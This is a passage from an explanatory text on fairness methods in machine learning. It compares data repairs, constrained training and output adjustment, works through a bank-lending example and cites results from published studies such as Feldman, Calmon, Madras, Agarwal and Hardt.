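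2. It removes every direct link from the protected and inadmissible features to the label.
3. It estimates the hidden attribute by alternating between two calculations. One finds how likely each value is for each person, and the other updates the model to fit those likelihoods.
4. It generates a new training set from the finished model and discards the hidden attribute.

Zheng and colleagues imitated missing information by deleting one useful attribute from each of the Adult and COMPAS datasets and six from Census-KDD, a larger census dataset. They trained random forests and neural networks on the repaired data, tested them on unrepaired records, and measured discrimination with a metric based on Capuchin's.

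| Dataset | Fall in discrimination | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 83% | 2.6% |

LatentPre preserved substantially more predictive performance than the earlier repair methods it was compared with, including Capuchin. In a related test, Zheng and colleagues kept the attributes but classed them as inadmissible, as a cautious user might when the attributes' role is unclear. Discrimination fell by 80%, 46% and 77%, while AUC fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2% respectively.

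They attribute the weaker result on COMPAS to the dataset's small size and to the close connection between race and the features that predict reoffending. A strong model can still pick up accidental patterns that reveal a person's group. When they generated a larger repaired dataset from the same records, a neural network's discrimination fell to a level comparable to that on the other datasets.

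The hidden attribute is meant to preserve accuracy, and the fairness comes from removing the links in step 2. Zheng and colleagues checked that the attribute they recovered was almost unrelated to sex and race, but their method already requires this. If resilience were more common among poorer students, LatentPre could recover only the part unrelated to wealth.

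## Repairing the features

Reweighing closed the gap in the bank's labels but not the gap in its decisions, because new applicants from group B still had lower incomes. A bank can also change the features. It can adjust incomes until they no longer differ between the groups, or replace the whole record with a description that doesn't reveal the group.

### Matching percentiles

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed giving the same feature value to people at the same percentile of their own groups. This quantile repair uses a numeric feature and each person's group to compute a new value of the feature. It neither needs nor changes task labels.

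Suppose the feature is a credit score, and group A's scores run 80 points higher than group B's at every percentile:

| Percentile within own group | Group A | Group B | Both groups, full repair | Group A, half repair | Group B, half repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60th | 660 | 580 | 620 | 640 | 600 |
| 80th | 700 | 620 | 660 | 680 | 640 |

Take someone in group B with a score of 620. The repair first finds that person's percentile within group B, the 80th. It then looks up the score at the 80th percentile of each group, 700 and 620, and assigns the median of the two, 660. In symbols,

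x′ = median over all groups g of F_g⁻¹(F_s(x)),

where F_s(x) is the percentile of x within the person's own group s, and F_g⁻¹ turns a percentile back into a value for group g. Feldman and colleagues chose the median because it brings the groups together with the least total movement of their distributions.

A bank that approves everyone with a repaired score of 660 or more now approves the top 20% of each group. The repair keeps the order of people within each group but can change the order of people from different groups. For example, an applicant from group A with 660 drops to 620, while one from group B with 620 rises to 660.

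Full repair may reduce accuracy too much, so the bank can move each score only part of the way, to (1 − λ)x + λx′. At λ = 0.5, the 80th-percentile scores become 680 and 640.

The repair works perfectly for a single feature. With several, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, so the features together can still reveal a person's group. Suppose that in both groups, half the people have high incomes and half have low incomes, and savings are also split evenly between large and small. Neither feature needs repair. But in group A the people with high incomes have large savings, while in group B they have small savings. A bank that approves only people with both high incomes and large savings then approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

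The method is also limited to values that can be ordered. Feldman and colleagues removed unordered categories from their datasets before the repair, so a bank using their procedure would have to drop addresses, one of the most obvious proxies.

Feldman and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on repaired data and averaged its accuracy on positive and negative cases, so that guessing would score 50%. On the Adult census data, full repair for sex reduced this figure from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, full repair for age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, so the model could no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones. They suspect the results differ because of how each dataset's outcomes relate to the protected attribute. When they repaired the Adult data for sex and race together, the loss in accuracy was close to the larger of the losses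 from repairing for each alone. They attribute this partly to the dataset's large size, since percentiles are unreliable in small subgroups.

### Rewriting records within limits

Calmon and colleagues treat repair as an optimization problem. Their method takes in features X, one outcome label Y and the protected attribute S, and returns altered features X′ and an altered label Y′. For each combination of group, features and label, it computes the probabilities of possible new features and labels, then draws the new record at random from them.

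The objective is to minimise the difference between the overall distribution of the new records, P(X′, Y′), and that of the originals, P(X, Y). Two constraints apply. The first limits discrimination in the new label. For any two groups s₁ and s₂ and either value y of the label,

| P(Y′ = y | S = s₁) / P(Y′ = y | S = s₂) − 1 | ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, no group's rate may exceed another's by more than 10% of the lower rate. The second constraint limits the change to each person's record. The analyst assigns a cost δ to every possible change, and the expected cost for a person with features x and label y in group s must stay below a limit c:

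E[ δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | S = s, X = x, Y = y ] ≤ c.

Without the second constraint, the bank could replace each applicant's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. This would preserve the overall distribution and make the label independent of the group, but the decision about each applicant would depend on a stranger's income and debts. Limiting only the average change wouldn't be enough, because it could still allow large changes to a few unusual records.

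Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 of the COMPAS defendants, with race and sex as protected attributes. The features were age, severity of the charge and number of prior crimes, each in two or three categories. Moving a person by one category of age or prior crimes cost 1, and changing the label from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend" cost 2. Changing it the other way cost 10,000, as did a jump of more than one category in age or prior crimes, which practically ruled these changes out. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the recorded rates of reoffending changed as follows:

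| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The new rate for men is 1.1 times the rate for white women, the most the constraint permits. The penalties on changing the data blocked any increase in recorded reoffending, so the method could only lower the higher rates. In the repaired data, nearly one in three of the black men who reoffended are recorded as not having done so.

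The method also moved some young men who had reoffended from the under-25 age category to the 25–45 category, which raised the recorded rate of reoffending among white men in the older category with one to three prior crimes. A repair that narrows the gaps between whole groups can therefore make a subgroup look worse.

The second test used age, education and income from the Adult data, with ε = 0.15. The method was allowed at most a 10% chance of lowering a person's recorded income and a 5% chance of moving their age by a decade. It could not reduce anyone's education. The repair increased the share of women with high incomes, most of all among educated older women and younger women with only eight years of education. The share of men with high incomes fell, but by much less than the women's share rose. Members of racial minorities received smaller increases than women did, partly because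 about half of them are men.

The two constraints can conflict. On the COMPAS data, with the limit on changes to individual records set at 0.25, Calmon and colleagues found no solution for ε below about 0.2. A smaller gap would require allowing larger changes.

The number of features is kept small because each added feature greatly increases the number of probabilities the method needs. The COMPAS features and label have 36 possible combinations, so with four groups there are 144 kinds of original record. The method needs a probability for turning each of these into each of the 36 possible new records, or 5,184 probabilities in total. One more feature with ten categories would increase that to 518,400. There would also be too few records to estimate how common each combination is, so Calmon and colleagues suggest merging similar categories first.

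Calmon and colleagues' discrimination constraint applies to the new label but not the new features, which matters when someone trains a model on the repaired data. If the model is allowed to use the protected attribute and reproduces the probabilities in that data, its average prediction for each group will match the repaired rates. If it isn't allowed to use the attribute, this holds only when the new label depends on the group solely through the new features. That condition can be added as a further constraint, but the problem is then no longer convex, so a standard solver is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution.

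### Describing people by prototypes

Zemel and colleagues replace the record altogether. Their method takes in the features, the group and one task label, and it describes each person by their similarity to a set of K prototypes. A prototype v_k is an imaginary person with a value for every feature, and the training procedure chooses those values. The distance from person x to prototype k is

d(x, v_k) = Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − v_kᵢ)²,

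where αᵢ is the importance of feature i. The method then turns distances into probabilities:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, v_j)).

If an applicant is at distance 1 from the first of two prototypes and distance 2 from the second, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Later models receive only these two numbers.

The training procedure minimises a loss with three parts,

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y,

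where the A's are weights that the producer chooses.

- **L_z, group parity**, adds up the differences between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype.
- **L_x, reconstruction**, is the squared error when the method tries to rebuild the original features from the prototypes. If the two prototypes have incomes of $60,000 and $30,000, the applicant's rebuilt income is 0.73 × 60,000 + 0.27 × 30,000, or about $52,000.
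- **L_y, prediction**, is the error in predicting the task label. Each prototype has its own estimated chance of a positive label. If these are 80% and 30%, the applicant's estimate is about 67%.

Zemel and colleagues also allow each group its own feature weights α. In their example, good grades in economics predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sport predicts it in another. With separate weights, each feature can count for more in the community where it is informative. On the Adult data, the weights for men and women differed most on whether a person had never married.

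The parity term worked as designed on the Adult data, where no prototype's average probability differed between men and women by more than 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues also tried to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, on all three datasets. However, their predictor was a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities. Groups with equal averages can still differ in their spread, as the 0.7 threshold example showed, and a more flexible model could detect that difference.

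### Training an encoder against an adversary

A producer who wants to catch such differences can train a more flexible model to look for them. Madras and colleagues do this with LAFTR, which trains up to four neural networks together:

1. An encoder turns each person's features into a list of numbers, the representation Z.
2. A decoder rebuilds the original features from Z and the person's group.
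3. A classifier predicts a task label from Z.
4. An adversary predicts the person's group from Z.

Because the decoder gets the group separately, the encoder doesn't need to store it in Z for the reconstruction to work. The combined objective is

L = α L_C + β L_Dec + γ L_Adv,

where L_C is the classifier's error, L_Dec is the reconstruction error and L_Adv is the adversary's success. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the encoder, decoder and classifier change to reduce L while the adversary stays fixed. In the other, the adversary changes to increase L. If it finds a trace of group membership, the next step pushes the encoder to remove that trace. After training, the producer keeps only the encoder.

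For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the share of group A that it identifies correctly, plus the same share for group B, minus 1. An adversary that correctly identifies 70% of group A and 60% of group B scores 0.3. One that always answers "group A" scores zero, even if 90% of the records come from group A. Madras and colleagues prefer this measure to the usual training loss for classifiers, which can train the adversary poorly when one group is much larger. With their measure, the score of the best possible adversary would also be an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any later model.

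For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the task label, and the objective averages its success over every combination of group and label. The producer can therefore aim for equal error rates before anyone has trained a final model, but only for a task whose labels are already available. On the Adult data, when Madras and colleagues required a small gap on a fairness measure, the objective designed for that measure usually gave the best accuracy. The results were less consistent elsewhere, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

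An alternative design gives the adversary only the classifier's predictions. Madras and colleagues show that, with an ideal adversary, this is equivalent to adding the fairness gap to the training objective as a penalty. The design then amounts to in-processing for one model and gives no reason to expect another model that uses the same representation to be fair.

The weights α and β determine how much information the representation keeps. In the Adult experiments, Madras and colleagues set β to zero, which turned the decoder off, so training rewarded the encoder only for keeping information that helped predict income. Such a representation would be of little use to the savings department. In their experiments on new tasks, they turned the decoder on because otherwise the adversary would "stamp out" information unrelated to the original label. They found that turning the classifier off then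 worked better.

The adversary used in training is only one of many models that people might later apply to the representation. On a dataset of patients' health records, Madras and colleagues trained a new network to predict from LAFTR's representation whether a patient was over 70. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% when the representation was trained without regard to fairness and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. The encoder had removed more than half, but not all, of the advantage over guessing. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, object that such methods give guarantees only against users specified in advance, and they propose adding random noise to the representation to extend the guarantee to other users.

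### Choosing the protected attributes later

All the repairs so far require choosing the protected attributes in advance. Creager instead trains an encoder that stores information about each attribute separately, so that someone can remove it later. The method takes a person's features and several protected attributes as input, and needs no task labels. It outputs a list z of general information and a list b with one number for each protected attribute.

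The method is a version of the variational autoencoder, which compresses records into a few numbers and learns to rebuild them. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z, b) + α log p(s | b)] − γ KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b)),

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and α and γ are again weights. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the features x. The second rewards each number bⱼ for predicting its own protected attribute. The third penalises any dependence between z and the numbers in b, or among those numbers. The last keeps the representation close to a simple standard distribution.

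Suppose the company trains such an encoder with sex, race and age group. Its loan team can delete the numbers for sex and race, while a medical team that needs sex to interpret test results can delete only the number for race. Deleting several numbers is also meant to protect combinations of groups, such as older black women. In tests on crime statistics for US communities and on photographs of faces, the method's trade-off between accuracy and fairness was at least as good as that of earlier disentanglement methods for most subgroups.

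The choice is limited to attributes that the producer recorded during training. The goals of the second and third terms also conflict when the attributes are correlated. If race and age group are correlated in the data, two numbers that predict them perfectly cannot be independent of each other, so the encoder cannot fully meet both goals.

The company also shouldn't give the full representation to a user it doesn't trust, because clearly separated columns contain the encoder's best estimate of each person's sex and race. The producer should delete the relevant columns before release, so the producer rather than the recipient has to choose which ones to delete.

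### How much the repair depends on one task

The promise of one repair for every task requires a method that doesn't favour the task its producer had in mind. The five repairs differ in this, and also in what they need to know about a new applicant:

| Repair | Task labels | What later models receive | Needs a new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | None | Altered values of the same features | Yes |
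| Calmon and colleagues | One, which the repair rewrites | Altered values of the same features | Yes |
| Zemel and colleagues | One | Similarity to each prototype | Yes, if the groups have separate feature weights |
| Madras and colleagues | None for demographic parity with the classifier off; one otherwise | A list of numbers | Yes, in their experiments |
| Creager | None | A list of numbers, without those for the chosen attributes | No |

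Calmon and colleagues achieve much of their improvement on the COMPAS data by changing the label. A team using the repaired data to predict something else, such as whether defendants will attend their court dates, would lose that benefit but still have features that were slightly distorted for a different problem.

Zemel and colleagues leave the label unchanged but use it to choose the prototypes. If the label is repayment, the prototypes will tend to separate people who repay from people who don't. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying but very different savings habits may then get nearly the same representation, and the savings department could not tell them apart. The reconstruction term counteracts this, and the producer can give it more weight, but the representation will then do somewhat worse on the other two terms.

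A producer who uses LAFTR with the classifier turned off may still need a label. In their main test on new tasks, Madras and colleagues used the equalized odds adversary, which needs the original label to compare error rates. Feldman and colleagues' repair uses no label, so it has no way to identify which differences between the groups matter for prediction, and it removes them all.

### Repairing each new applicant

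A model trained on repaired features works as intended only on repaired features. If the bank learns from repaired credit scores to approve everyone with 660 or more, but applies this rule to new applicants' original scores, it will approve the top 40% of group A and fewer than 20% of group B. To approve the same share of each group, it must repair every new score first.

In the arrangement McNamara and colleagues propose, repairing the features remains the credit bureau's job for every applicant. With quantile repair, the bureau must keep the percentile tables and find out which group each applicant belongs to.

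The tables also go out of date. If group B's scores rise by 20 points after the bureau creates the tables, the person at the group's 80th percentile now has 640. The old tables place 640 above the 80th percentile and convert it to 680, while someone at the 80th percentile of group A still gets 660, so the repair now favours group B. The bureau can update the tables, but then the same repaired score no longer corresponds to the same original score, and the bank may have to retrain its models. Changing a neural encoder is more disruptive, because each number in the new representation may mean something completely different.

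Calmon and colleagues' mapping from old records to new ones depends on the outcome, but nobody yet knows whether a new applicant will repay. They therefore average the mapping over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability given the applicant's features and group. If the limits on individual changes depend on the outcome, the applicant's limit becomes an average too.

The result is still random, so two people in the same group with identical records can receive different altered records and different decisions. An applicant could also apply again hoping for a better draw, unless the bureau stores the first one.

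### Judging people on altered data

Someone with a credit score of 700 may reasonably ask why the bank treated it as 660. Whether the bank has a good answer depends on what the original score measures.

Suppose first that a score means the same thing in both groups, so that 88% of people with 700 repay and 70% of people with 620 do. After full repair, group A applicants with 700 and group B applicants with 620 all have 660. If there are equally many of each, a model will estimate a 79% chance of repayment for all of them. Under the lending terms described earlier, the bank gains only from applicants above 86%, so it will refuse all of these applicants, including those it would have been right to approve.

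Suppose instead that the score understates the reliability of group B, perhaps because it depends partly on the length of a person's credit history and the group has had less access to credit. People from group B with a score of 620 might then repay as often as people from group A with a score of 700. The repaired score would predict repayment better than the original, and the bank could approve reliable people it used to refuse.

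Quantile repair makes the same change in both cases. A producer with reliable repayment labels could check which case applies. Feldman and colleagues note that a loss of accuracy may be welcome if the original accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions. As with relabelling, this argument applies more to past hiring decisions than to loan defaults.

As an earlier example of comparing people within groups, Feldman and colleagues point to a Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The rule compares students with their own classmates, using the school as a proxy for the conditions they studied in. School is correlated with race, but the rule does not use race itself, whereas quantile repair by race uses the protected attribute directly. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court found that an employer had discriminated against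 the majority group by setting aside the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because they had a disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues see a circularity here that any repair of disparate impact has to address.

Altered data can also make a decision harder to explain. McNamara and colleagues keep repaired records in the same format as the originals, so people can still interpret them using what they know about incomes and debts. Under Zemel and colleagues' method, a loan officer could at least describe the prototype that an applicant most resembles. A neural encoder produces numbers that can't be described this way, so an officer who receives only those numbers cannot tell a refused applicant whether a higher income would have helped.

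## The cases for constraining the learner and for adjusting its outputs

A bank that needs one fair model of repayment can leave its records unaltered and change how it trains the model (in-processing), or train the model as usual and change which of the model's scores lead to a loan (post-processing). By the time it does either, the bank knows what it wants to predict and which fairness standard applies, while someone who repairs data for unknown uses knows neither.

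### Giving up no more than the constraint requires

A credit bureau that repairs data for every possible use must hide any difference between the groups, because it can't tell which differences a future model will use. A training algorithm works on one task with access to the labels, the error measure and the fairness constraint, so it can leave most differences between the groups in place and change only the decisions that violate the constraint.

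A short argument shows why this should never cost more accuracy than a repair. Suppose the bank trains a fair model h on repaired records f(x). Then h(f(x)) is itself a rule that turns original records into decisions. A search through all the fair rules on original records would include this one, so

lowest error of any fair rule on x ≤ error of h(f(x)).

The argument relies on the search covering rules as complicated as h(f(x)) and finding the best one. Real training algorithms search limited families of rules and can miss the best one. If the repair uses each person's group, as quantile repair does, the search must also cover rules that use group membership.

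Sohn and colleagues found the same advantage when they compared their task-specific pre-processing repair with two in-processing methods. The in-processing methods tended to offer better combinations of accuracy and fairness, as the researchers had expected, because in-processing adjusts the decision boundary for both goals at once. Ferrara also names this trade-off as the main advantage of in-processing, and its dependence on particular model architectures as the main disadvantage.

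*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the penalties that in-processing methods use into three families. Some compare a statistic of the predictions across groups, such as the average score. Others compare the internal representations that a neural network computes before making its prediction. The rest measure any dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute. Liu and colleagues warn that a penalty built for one fairness standard may do little for another. The analyst must also find a suitable weight for the penalty by trial and error, since they can't tell from the weight how large a gap will remain.

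### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that lets the bank state the permitted gap directly. The method treats the training algorithm as a black box and works with any that accepts a different weight for each record. It covers demographic parity, equalized odds and many other standards, but not calibration or equal precision.

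The bank wants the classifier with the lowest error whose violation of each constraint k, written γ_k, is no more than a tolerance c_k. For demographic parity, the constraints say that each group's approval rate may be neither too far above nor too far below the overall rate. The method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, which acts as a price for violating it, and combines everything into one expression called the Lagrangian:

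L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λ_k (γ_k(Q) − c_k).

Here Q is a randomized classifier, a collection of ordinary classifiers with a probability of using each. The method looks for the Q that minimizes L against the multipliers that maximize it. This is a two-player game, and its solution is a point where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Consider the applicants from the reweighing example, where 75% of high earners repaid in both groups. High earners make up 64% of group A and 32% of group B. This time the classifier may use both income and group. The method proceeds as follows:

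1. It starts with multipliers that cancel each other out, so the first round is ordinary training. The classifier approves all the high earners and is right about 79% of applicants, with a gap of 32 points.
2. It adds each constraint's violation, multiplied by a step size, to a running total θ_k and sets λ_k = cap × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)). The prices of violated constraints rise, while the cap limits the sum of all the prices.
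3. It converts the prices into costs for individual decisions. With two groups of equal size, approving someone from group A now costs δ more than before, and approving someone from group B costs δ less.
4. It trains a new classifier to minimise the total cost, measures the new violations and returns to step 2.
5. It stops when neither player could improve the result by more than a chosen amount, and returns the average of all the classifiers. For each applicant, the bank picks one of them at random.

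Ordinary training charges 1 for each mistake and nothing for a correct decision. At δ = 0.3, the costs become:

| | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Difference (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Group A, not repaid | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Group B, repaid | 1 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Group B, not repaid | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the difference between the two costs affects which decision is better, so the bank can use that difference as the record's weight in training.

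At δ = 0.3 the classifier's decisions don't change. Refusing a high earner in group A carries an average loss of 0.75, and approving one carries 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. Once δ passes 0.5, approval carries the larger loss, and the next classifier refuses everyone in group A. The approval rates are then 0% for group A and 32% for the other group, so the violation has changed direction and δ starts to fall.

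Neither classifier is fair, but a half-and-half mixture of them approves 32% of each group. It classifies 71% of applicants correctly, and no other rule based on income and group achieves demographic parity with fewer mistakes. The drawback is that one high earner from group A may get a loan while another does not, purely by chance. A bank that objects to this can try a range of values for δ and keep the best single classifier. Agarwal and colleagues call this simpler version of the method grid search. In this example, no single classifier would close the gap with so few mistakes. With more features, the bank would usually have more intermediate rules to choose from.

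The method needs to know people's groups during training but not afterwards, so a bank can also apply it to a classifier that sees only income. With no other information, that classifier can't close the gap without treating high and low earners alike. The most accurate way to do so is to refuse everyone, which is right only 55% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final classifier's error can exceed that of the best fair mixture of classifiers from the family the bank chose. The bound shrinks as the data grow, and for most common families, quadrupling the number of records roughly halves it. The guarantee on each group's approval rate is weaker for smaller groups. With the same cap, requiring ten times the precision raises the bound on the number of rounds a hundredfold.

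They tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets: the Adult census data, COMPAS, records of American law students taking the bar exam, and a Dutch census. It matched or beat Kamiran and Calders's reweighing and relabelling almost everywhere. Reweighing traded accuracy for fairness efficiently but often left a substantial gap between groups. Another method often did better than relabelling on both accuracy and fairness.

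### Training weights and repaired data

The weights in the table resemble those from Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, which were 0.75, 1.375, 1.5 and 0.786 for the same four rows. Agarwal and colleagues note that grid search can produce the reweighing weights exactly with the costs for equalized odds, which include a separate adjustment for each combination of group and outcome. For the bank, the adjustments would be 0.25 and −0.5 for repaid loans in groups A and B, and 0.375 and −0.214 for unpaid loans.

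Larger adjustments effectively change labels. If δ reaches 1.2, the penalty is 1 for refusing someone from group A who repaid and 1.2 for approving that person. The training algorithm then receives the record as an unpaid loan with a weight of 0.2. Each round of this in-processing method therefore consists of a pre-processing step followed by ordinary training.

Reweighing calculates its weights once, from the labels. In the income example it left the gap at 32 points, and it would do so even if the model could see each person's group. The reductions method instead checks the decisions after each round and keeps adjusting the weights until the gap closes.

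In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) show how far the three categories overlap. They prove that, for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, the most accurate fair classifier compares each person's true probability of repayment, given their features and group, with a threshold that depends on the group. In the income example, the thresholds are 75% for group A and 25% for group B. High earners in group A are exactly at their threshold, so the bank approves half of them at random.

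A bank can reach these thresholds in three ways. It can train a model as usual and apply the two thresholds afterwards, penalize mistakes differently in each group during training, or resample the data so that an ordinary threshold of 50% has the same effect. To resample a group whose threshold should be H, Zeng and colleagues multiply the number of positive records by 1 − H and the number of negative records by H, and then rescale. The bank would multiply group A's repaid loans by 0.25 and its unpaid loans by 0.75, and do the reverse for group B. A repaid loan in group A then has a third of the weight of an unpaid one, compared with 55% under reweighing.

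In theory, then, pre-processing can be as accurate as in-processing and post-processing when the producer designs it for the task. The accuracy advantage comes from using information about the task, which in-processing does by default. The bank must train trial classifiers to find the resampling factors, which depend on the repayment labels and the chosen fairness standard, so the savings department could not reuse the result.

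Zeng and colleagues also prove that each further point cut from the gap reduces accuracy by at least as much as the point before. A bank that can tolerate a small gap may therefore avoid the steepest losses in accuracy.

### Adjusting the decisions of a finished model

Hardt and colleagues developed a standard post-processing method along with their definitions of equal opportunity and equalized odds. The method takes a trained model's score and a person's group and returns a new decision. To set it up, the bank needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes, but not the features or the model itself.

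Suppose a different model sorts the bank's 200 past applicants into high and low scorers:

| | High score, repaid | High score, not repaid | Low score, repaid | Low score, not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Group B | 18 | 14 | 12 | 56 |

If the bank approves the high scorers, it makes the correct decision for 154 of the 200 people, or 77%. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

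The bank can change these rates by choosing, for each group, the probability of approving a high scorer and the probability of approving a low scorer. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the achievable points for a group form a four-sided region. For group A, its corners are:

- (0, 0), if the bank refuses everyone.
- (0.2, 0.8), if it approves only high scorers.
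- (0.8, 0.2), if it approves only low scorers.
- (1, 1), if it approves everyone.

Group B's region has corners at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.6), (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 1). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the bank must choose a point where the two regions overlap.

Finding the best point is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities of approving high and low scorers in group A, and b₁ and b₀ the same for group B. Refusing everyone would be right about 110 people, so the number of correct decisions is

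110 + 40a₁ − 20a₀ + 4b₁ − 44b₀.

The coefficient 40, for example, is the 48 high scorers in group A who repaid minus the 8 who did not. The bank maximises this total subject to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.6b₁ + 0.4b₀

0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.2b₁ + 0.8b₀.

The solution leaves group B's decisions unchanged, with b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 0. In group A, the bank approves high scorers with probability 0.733 and low scorers with probability 0.067. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, and accuracy falls from 77% to 71%.

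On average, 12 people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans, and nobody in group B gains one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without directly benefiting the other. It adds that the most accurate way to equalise true positive rates generally lowers one group's rate and raises the other's. In the bank's case, it only lowers group A's rate.

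If the bank required only equal opportunity, which allows false positive rates to differ, it could instead raise group B's true positive rate to 80% by approving half of the group's low scorers. But it would then lend to 42 people in group B who don't repay, up from 14, and accuracy would fall to 66%. The most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity is to refuse a quarter of group A's high scorers, which keeps accuracy at 72%. A method that minimises mistakes will therefore level down here unless the bank gives it a different objective.

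Part of the problem is that this score predicts repayment less well in group B, and adjusting the outputs cannot add the missing information. A training algorithm with access to the features might find a feature that separates reliable from unreliable borrowers in group B. Hardt and colleagues recommend trying better features and more data first, and adjusting the outputs only when that is no longer possible. They also think equalized odds gives the lender a useful incentive to improve its predictions about a minority, because the lender bears the cost of poor ones.

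### Thresholds for detailed scores

Most credit models produce many different scores. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces a curve of false and true positive rates for each group, called the ROC curve. For equal opportunity, the bank finds one threshold per group that gives the same true positive rate, and it needs no randomness if the scores are fine-grained enough. Equalized odds is harder because the groups' curves may not meet at a useful pair of rates. The bank may then need two thresholds for a group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one and deciding at random in between. At any given false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve limits the true positive rate the bank can reach for all groups.

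Hardt and colleagues tried this on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Asian, black, Hispanic and white people as the groups. They assumed a lender who profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The lender would make the most profit with a separate threshold for each group and no fairness constraint. The other policies earned these shares of that maximum:

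| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people when the same threshold applied to everyone. Equal opportunity removed that difference at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit. These figures apply to one score and one assumed lender, but they show how much the choice of standard can matter. A repair that hides all differences between the groups commits every user to demographic parity, which was the most expensive standard in this case.

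Because the adjustment uses only scores, groups and outcomes, it can't take into account why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations to show this. In the first, the score includes a feature that reveals a person's group but has no other bearing on the outcome, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the second, the score measures wealth, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both situations, so the method makes the same correction. Capuchin's users can treat the two cases differently because they specify which features are admissible.

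### When adjusting the outputs is enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that a correction made after training loses no accuracy compared with one made during training if the score is the true probability of repayment given a person's features and group. Two people from the same group with the same true probability are interchangeable for accuracy and error rates, so using their features again would not improve the correction.

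Real scores only approximate this ideal score, R*. Let d be the largest difference, over all thresholds t, both groups and both outcomes, between the shares of people above the threshold under the two scores:

d = max | P(R > t | S = s, Y = y) − P(R* > t | S = s, Y = y) |.

If each mistake costs at most 1, the best adjustment of R satisfies equalized odds with an average loss of

loss(adjusted R) ≤ loss(best fair predictor) + 2√2 × d.

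With d = 0.02, the adjusted model's error rate is at most 5.7 percentage points above that of the best possible predictor with equalized odds. The theorem bounds only the extra loss from correcting the model after training. If equalized odds itself greatly reduces profit, as in the credit example, the adjusted model can be close to the best predictor with equalized odds and still be much less profitable than the original.

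*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen when the starting model is not close to the ideal score. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group A contains 95% of those who repay and only 5% of those who don't, and a credit check correctly predicts repayment for 90% of people in each group. A model that only outputs yes or no makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone in group A and nobody in group B. This rule is right 95% of the time and ignores the credit check.

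Adjusting this model's outputs cannot repair it, because its decisions carry no information beyond group membership. The only ways to equalise the error rates are to approve everyone, refuse everyone or decide at random with the same odds for both groups, and each of these is right half the time. A bank that had followed the credit check instead would have satisfied equalized odds and been right 90% of the time.

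The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because a yes-or-no answer is far from the true probability. Adjustment would succeed if the model gave that probability as a score. In group A, the probability is 99% for people who pass the credit check and 68% for people who fail it. In group B, it is 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 80% for group A and 20% for group B would reproduce the credit check's decisions. A bank that plans to adjust its model's outputs should keep the scores as well as the decisions.

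Scores don't always solve the problem, however. In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the model is a scorecard that can use only one feature. Group membership is again the best predictor, so ordinary training selects it and drops the credit check. The scores then differ only by group, and no threshold can recover the information in the credit check. Training with a fairness constraint would have selected the credit check instead.

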